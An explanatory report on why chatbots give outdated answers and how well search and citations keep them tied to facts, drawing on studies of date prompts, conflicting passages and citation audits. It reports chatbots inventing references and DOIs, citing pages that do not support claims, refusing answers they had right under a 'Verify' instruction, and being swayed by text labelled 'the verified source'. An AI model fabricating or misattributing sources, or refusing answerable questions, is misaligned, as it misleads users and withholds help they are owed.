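A model can't get the current date from its weights, and the word "today" in its training text refers to many different days. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that Claude's apps supply the date in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. Developers who use the model through its programming interface don't get those prompts, so they may have to supply the date themselves.

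A model that knows today's date and its own knowledge cutoff can work out how long the gap is, but not what happened in it. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt of 24 July, instructs Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone today. When a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search.

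A date in the system prompt is often not enough to make a model give a newer fact. Phan and Nguyen put the same date in different places and asked models about 80 old addresses, this time leaving out the old province's name. The table shows how often models gave only the old province.

| Where the date appears | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68% to 100% for ten of 12 models | 70% to 78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3 |
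| "As of ..." at the start of the question | 10% to 86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

With reasoning off, moving the date from the system prompt to the question cut the share of GPT-6's answers that gave only the old province by 74 percentage points. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model may treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as the period to answer for. When given a tool that looks up the date, five of six models without reasoning never used it. The sixth used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

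Dates can also make answers worse. The same "as of" phrase lowered the accuracy of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 points each on wards that had stayed in their province, because the models placed them in a neighbouring one. Phan and Nguyen planned these experiments on date placement after seeing their first results, and ran most of them only once, so small differences between models mean little.

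Telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date also works imperfectly, which matters to anyone testing forecasts on past events. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on 65% of questions about later events and 51% of questions where a later event affected the answer only indirectly. Asking it to think step by step lowered the 51% to 25%, and Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning led it to recall later facts. This fits the Vietnamese results, where reasoning helped because the user wanted the later fact.

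GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions rose to 66% when it was told to first restate its cutoff and then list relevant facts with their years. A date in a prompt is therefore an instruction that a model may or may not follow, and the model can still use what it learned about later periods.

### Why retraining and editing have not solved the problem

Retraining moves a model's cutoff forward, but its knowledge immediately starts to go out of date again, and large models are impractical to retrain often. Developers can instead continue training an existing model on new text, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning new material damages the model's existing abilities.

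New training text doesn't remove the old facts either. Phan and Nguyen tested 13 releases of Claude, and the nine most recent had learned of Vietnam's reform. Seven of those nine gave the new province alone for at most 10% of the plain questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for about half, which shows that the default answer can change, but Haiku 5.5, from the same generation, hardly ever gave the new province unprompted.

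Researchers can also edit a fact directly in a model's weights, but they first have to know which facts are outdated, as Elbadry and colleagues point out. Many editing tests treat each change separately, whereas one law in Vietnam changed thousands of linked facts at once. A model can know the main change without knowing the details. GPT-6, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could name the province that replaced each of the 29 absorbed provinces. But even when the question mentioned the reform, they named the right new ward for only 40%, 46% and 65% of the old wards, respectively, though some of the failures were empty answers. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether an edit can change a model's default answer as well as what it knows.

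Developers can add a few recent facts to a system prompt by hand. The July system prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. The model couldn't have learned this in training, and Anthropic could foresee that users would ask about it. But no developer will write a notice about the price of a visitor permit in Larkmoor, so a chatbot has to look it up, and the search may still return last year's price list.

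## Do search and citations keep an answer tied to the facts?

Search and citations only partly keep an answer tied to the facts. Search greatly reduces errors when the chatbot can find a page that states the answer, and most links in recent chatbots' answers lead to real pages. But a chatbot can misread a good page or accurately repeat an outdated one, and audits in 2026 found many citations to pages that did not support the claim. A citation makes a claim easier to check, but it is weak evidence that the claim is right.

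### From question to citation

Suppose a Larkmoor resident asks for the price of a visitor permit, which the council raised in October. A chatbot with search goes through six stages, and it can fail at any of them:

| Stage | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Deciding to search | It gives the old price from memory. |
| Writing the query | It searches for "Larkmoor parking charges" and gets hourly rates for car parks. |
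| Choosing pages | It picks last year's price list. |
| Reading | It opens the current list but takes the price of a resident permit. |
| Writing | It adds a discount for pensioners that the list doesn't mention. |
| Citing | It gives the right price but links to the council's page on fines. |

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave research agents ten biomedical search tools and asked them questions that researchers have not yet settled. The agents tended to abandon the tools on the hardest questions. Blocking the tools altogether hardly changed the score of the model most prone to this.

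In an example from the EBU's Toolkit, the Swedish-language service of Finland's Yle asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, although the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. ChatGPT had found a good page but failed to use it, probably because it had learned in training that Francis was pope.

Canada's CBC asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot had accurately repeated a CBC article from 2023. A reader could have discovered ChatGPT's mistake about the Pope by following its link, but Copilot's link led to the same outdated information, so a reader could have caught that mistake only by noticing the article's date.

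ChatGPT relied too little on its source and Copilot relied too much on its own, so an instruction to trust the documents, or to distrust them, would fix only one of these errors.

A link may also hide where the information came from. Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to another Gemini chat. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that search tools cited copied versions of articles and made-up links. Chatbots also fail to cite pages they have read. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the average answer from Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar left about three relevant websites uncited.

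### How much search helps

The best evidence comes from tests that put the same questions to the same models with search on and off. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC news in six languages. With search on, four of the six got more than 90% right. In the comparison without search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%.

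The events happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so search was bound to matter. The models still did much better than the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which suggests that some answers could be guessed from the options. When the researchers removed the options in a smaller test, scores fell by 16% to 17% on average. BBC articles are also unusually easy to find on the web, so questions about a local council would probably be harder.

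More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right page. When it did find the page, its answer was nearly always right. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details.

Search helps less when no single page contains the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. Part of that improvement may come from the demand for citations, because a model without search has to cite from memory. By contrast, on SimpleQA's short questions, GPT-5 with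 search reached 95.1%, close to the maximum possible given the mistakes in the answer key.

These models are all out of date, but the comparisons are fair because only the search setting changed.

### NewsGuard's contrary result

A year-on-year comparison seems to show that search made chatbots worse. NewsGuard asks ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news, and its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated the false claim 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, they stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard blames web search, which it says exposed the chatbots to unreliable sites and propaganda.

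The last two rows of this table follow from NewsGuard's figures:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots repeated more false claims in 2025, but they also debunked more. If they had answered every question in 2025 with the same error rate as their 2024 answers, the figure in the first row would have risen to 26%. About half of the increase therefore comes from answering more often. The rest could come from bad search results, different false claims, or harder questions that the chatbots had previously declined. NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbots with search off, so it can't show that search was the cause.

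NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in its explanation, because it sells ratings of news sources and promotes its data as a way to provide "guardrails for generative AI models" (NewsGuard, 2025). This interest is a reason to want independent evidence that unvetted sources caused the rise, though not a reason to doubt NewsGuard's counts.

The result doesn't contradict the matched tests. Suzgun and colleagues asked about events that the BBC had reported, so a search could find a reliable page, whereas NewsGuard chose claims that unreliable sites were spreading, sometimes before reputable sites had debunked them.

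### When a document contradicts the model's memory

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how models respond when a document contradicts the answer they would give without it. They collected 3,629 questions about dated events and had a language model write three passages for each question: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer, and one that did not contain the answer. They also asked each question without a passage to see whether the model could already answer it.

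One instruction, Baseline, was to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge, and to give the answer the model judged correct if the two conflicted. Another, Verify, was to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline. The table covers 1,827 questions about events before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | False passage: gave the false answer, Baseline | False passage: gave the false answer, Verify | True passage: right, Baseline | True passage: right, Verify |
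|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Verify made every model do worse on both true and false passages, even though it sounds like the safer instruction. When asked which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini correctly answered the America First Caucus under Baseline, whichever passage it saw. Under Verify, it repeated the false passage's "Freedom First Caucus" and declined to answer when it saw the true passage.

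The harm came from telling models to prefer the passage to their own knowledge, not from telling them to check it. In a further test on 902 questions, models adopted more false answers when told to put the passage first without checking it than they did under Baseline. All five models tested adopted fewer false answers under Verify than under that instruction.

Telling the model that passages could be misleading and that it should put its own knowledge first restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that Verify had displaced, and hardly changed accuracy on true passages. But this works only if the model's knowledge is right. The same instruction could make a chatbot with outdated knowledge more likely to keep naming Francis as pope after reading a page about Leo XIV.

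For events after the cutoff, the models seldom had the correct answer, and they adopted the false one in 72% to 94% of cases even under Baseline. A sensible rule would therefore depend on who published the page and whether the fact could have changed since the cutoff.

Lai and Huang gave each model a single passage that read like a news report. A real search returns several pages, and disagreement among them might alert the model to a problem. The models they tested are also old. But the results fit those of Kumar and Chopra, who got most models to abandon right answers by attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source".

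Outdated passages can have the same effect as false ones. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that come with passages. For questions whose answers can change, the researchers scored each model by the share of its answers that matched current facts minus the share that matched the old answer key. Qwen2.5-7B scored +2.7 points without the passages, slightly favouring current facts, and −12.2 points with them, favouring the old answers. The size of the shift is uncertain because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and the researchers' automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time in a sample, but the direction matches Copilot's mistake about NATO.

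### Scoring citations

Researchers use two measures to score citations. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, counting only statements that need a citation. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

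$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an answer has ten citations and makes eight statements that need one. The citations fully support six of the statements, and seven of the citations support the statement next to them. Citation recall is 6/8, or 75%, and citation precision is 7/10, or 70%. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 75%, because two statements would still lack full support.

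An answer can score 100% on both measures and still be outdated or incomplete, and a statement without support may still be true.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test, SourceCheckup, to seven models and 800 medical questions. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The test was fairly lenient. In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else. The language model that checked statements against sources matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

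The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers, since more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. Answers in a sample from the earlier version averaged between four and five statements. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about a fifth of answers that long would be fully supported.

FACTS Grounding tests a narrower skill. It gives the model a document and asks for a long answer based entirely on it, so the model doesn't have to find anything. Google DeepMind (2024) explains that an answer must both satisfy the request and stick to the document, and that the original test used judge models from three companies to limit favouritism. Google DeepMind (2025) released an updated version in December 2025, along with a separate test of answering questions with search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives these scores:

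| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 75.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search but 5 points lower on grounding. Finding an answer and staying within a document are evidently different skills. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the scores are a baseline rather than a guide to current chatbots.

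### Invented, mismatched or added afterwards

An invented reference names a work or page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), researchers tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. When a link failed, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted the link as invented if they found no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

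By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight chatbots with search. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for that difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which was lower than that of most of the chatbots.

Counts like these can be wrong because the archive hasn't saved every page and because software can garble a genuine reference while reading it. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A reader questioned the figure, and a re-examination showed that it did not hold. Lost spaces had broken real identifiers, and table fragments had been mistaken for missing works.

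A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real, either. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports on researchers at Deakin University who had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on mental health. It invented 35 of its 176 references and gave most of them a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. About 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. (The BMJ Open audit likewise found no chatbot with a fully accurate reference list.)

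A mismatched citation leads to a real source that does not support the claim. In Jeong's tests, 0.7% of 4,863 citations did not lead to a real record, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. One agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an eye study that did not mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial in its text. The 15.9% is uncertain because a language model judged the citations, and a model from another family put the share at 10.6%.

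A model may write a sentence from memory and then look for a page that seems to fit, or separate software may add links to the finished text. In both cases the cited page was not the basis for the claim, though it may still support the claim and be useful to the reader. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the system found the page before or after writing the claim. They would need a log of what the system read and when.

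*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that even a source that exists and supports the claim may be inadequate for the user's purpose. Copilot's article on NATO, for example, was too old.

### Audits of research agents

Deep research agents cite far more pages than ordinary chatbots do, but many of those pages don't support the claims they are cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) compared the claims in reports by 14 models with the pages they cited. At least 94% of the leading models' links worked, and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% led to a page that supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%, while GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

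These shares are much lower than Jeong's, partly because the subjects and the grading differed. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues' software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so some citations may have been counted as failures for sentences they were never meant to cover.

Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made citations less accurate. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have too much to read. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who takes a long list of working links as a sign of quality could be badly misled.

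Many agents consist of several models that pass text to one another, and a fact or its citation can be lost in the process. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 20 research questions to trace errors through three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations, as a share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
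| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

Low citation recall can result from poor citations or from invented facts. MS-Agent sometimes cited another model's notes instead of the original page, which makes a statement hard to check but not necessarily false. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. MS-Agent may invent less than AI-Q, even though its citation recall is half as high. If the shares in the last column apply to every failed statement, about 8% of the statements in MS-Agent's reports were hallucinations, compared with 13% in AI-Q's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's.

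The tracing method is only moderately reliable. Its verdicts exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Which remedies work?

*Restricting sources* keeps out propaganda, satire and copied articles. It would probably help with the false claims that NewsGuard tests, though NewsGuard's audit did not compare chatbots with and without it. It does not keep out old pages. CBC had asked Copilot to use CBC's own material where possible, and the outdated article on NATO was from CBC. A Larkmoor chatbot that searched only the council's website could still find last year's price list unless someone removed it or the chatbot checked dates. A list of approved English-language sources would also not help people who ask about local news in Hindi.

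*Quoting passages* preserves the source's wording. Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it copied from single pages, but in 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes, which combined several pages. They therefore gave the extracts, instead of the notes, to the model that writes the final report. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation.

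| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change reduced the quality of the reports. But the recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the five-point gains may be partly due to chance. A quotation shows only that the source contains the words, and it can mislead without the surrounding text.

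Checking an answer before release works best for links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and, if not, whether an archive has the page. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. A link checker would also pass a fake DOI that leads to an unrelated paper, so a person or a model still has to read the page.

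Programs can do some of that reading. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks research papers. Its developers tested the checking by redirecting some citations to the wrong work and stretching some claims beyond their evidence. In three trials the system caught every planted error, with no false alarms on untouched citations and two on untouched claims. This is promising, but mistakes that arise naturally may be harder to spot than those the developers planted.

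A page that misleads a chatbot, such as Copilot's 2023 article on NATO, can also mislead a checker. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct false claims, but weaker models with search still sometimes did worse than the best models without it. Like an answer, a check depends on which pages the search finds and how well the model reads them.

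Chatbots that decline to answer when evidence is insufficient avoid some false answers but also withhold some true ones. Under the Verify instruction in FutureBench, GPT-5.1 lost many right answers even when the passage supported them, and 97.5% of those losses were refusals. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots repeated fewer falsehoods in 2024 than in 2025, but they also debunked fewer.

A chatbot can still give a useful partial answer when its search doesn't find everything. If it finds only last year's price list, it can tell the Larkmoor resident that a permit cost £40 last year and that it found no current price. It can also tell the resident where to ask the council.
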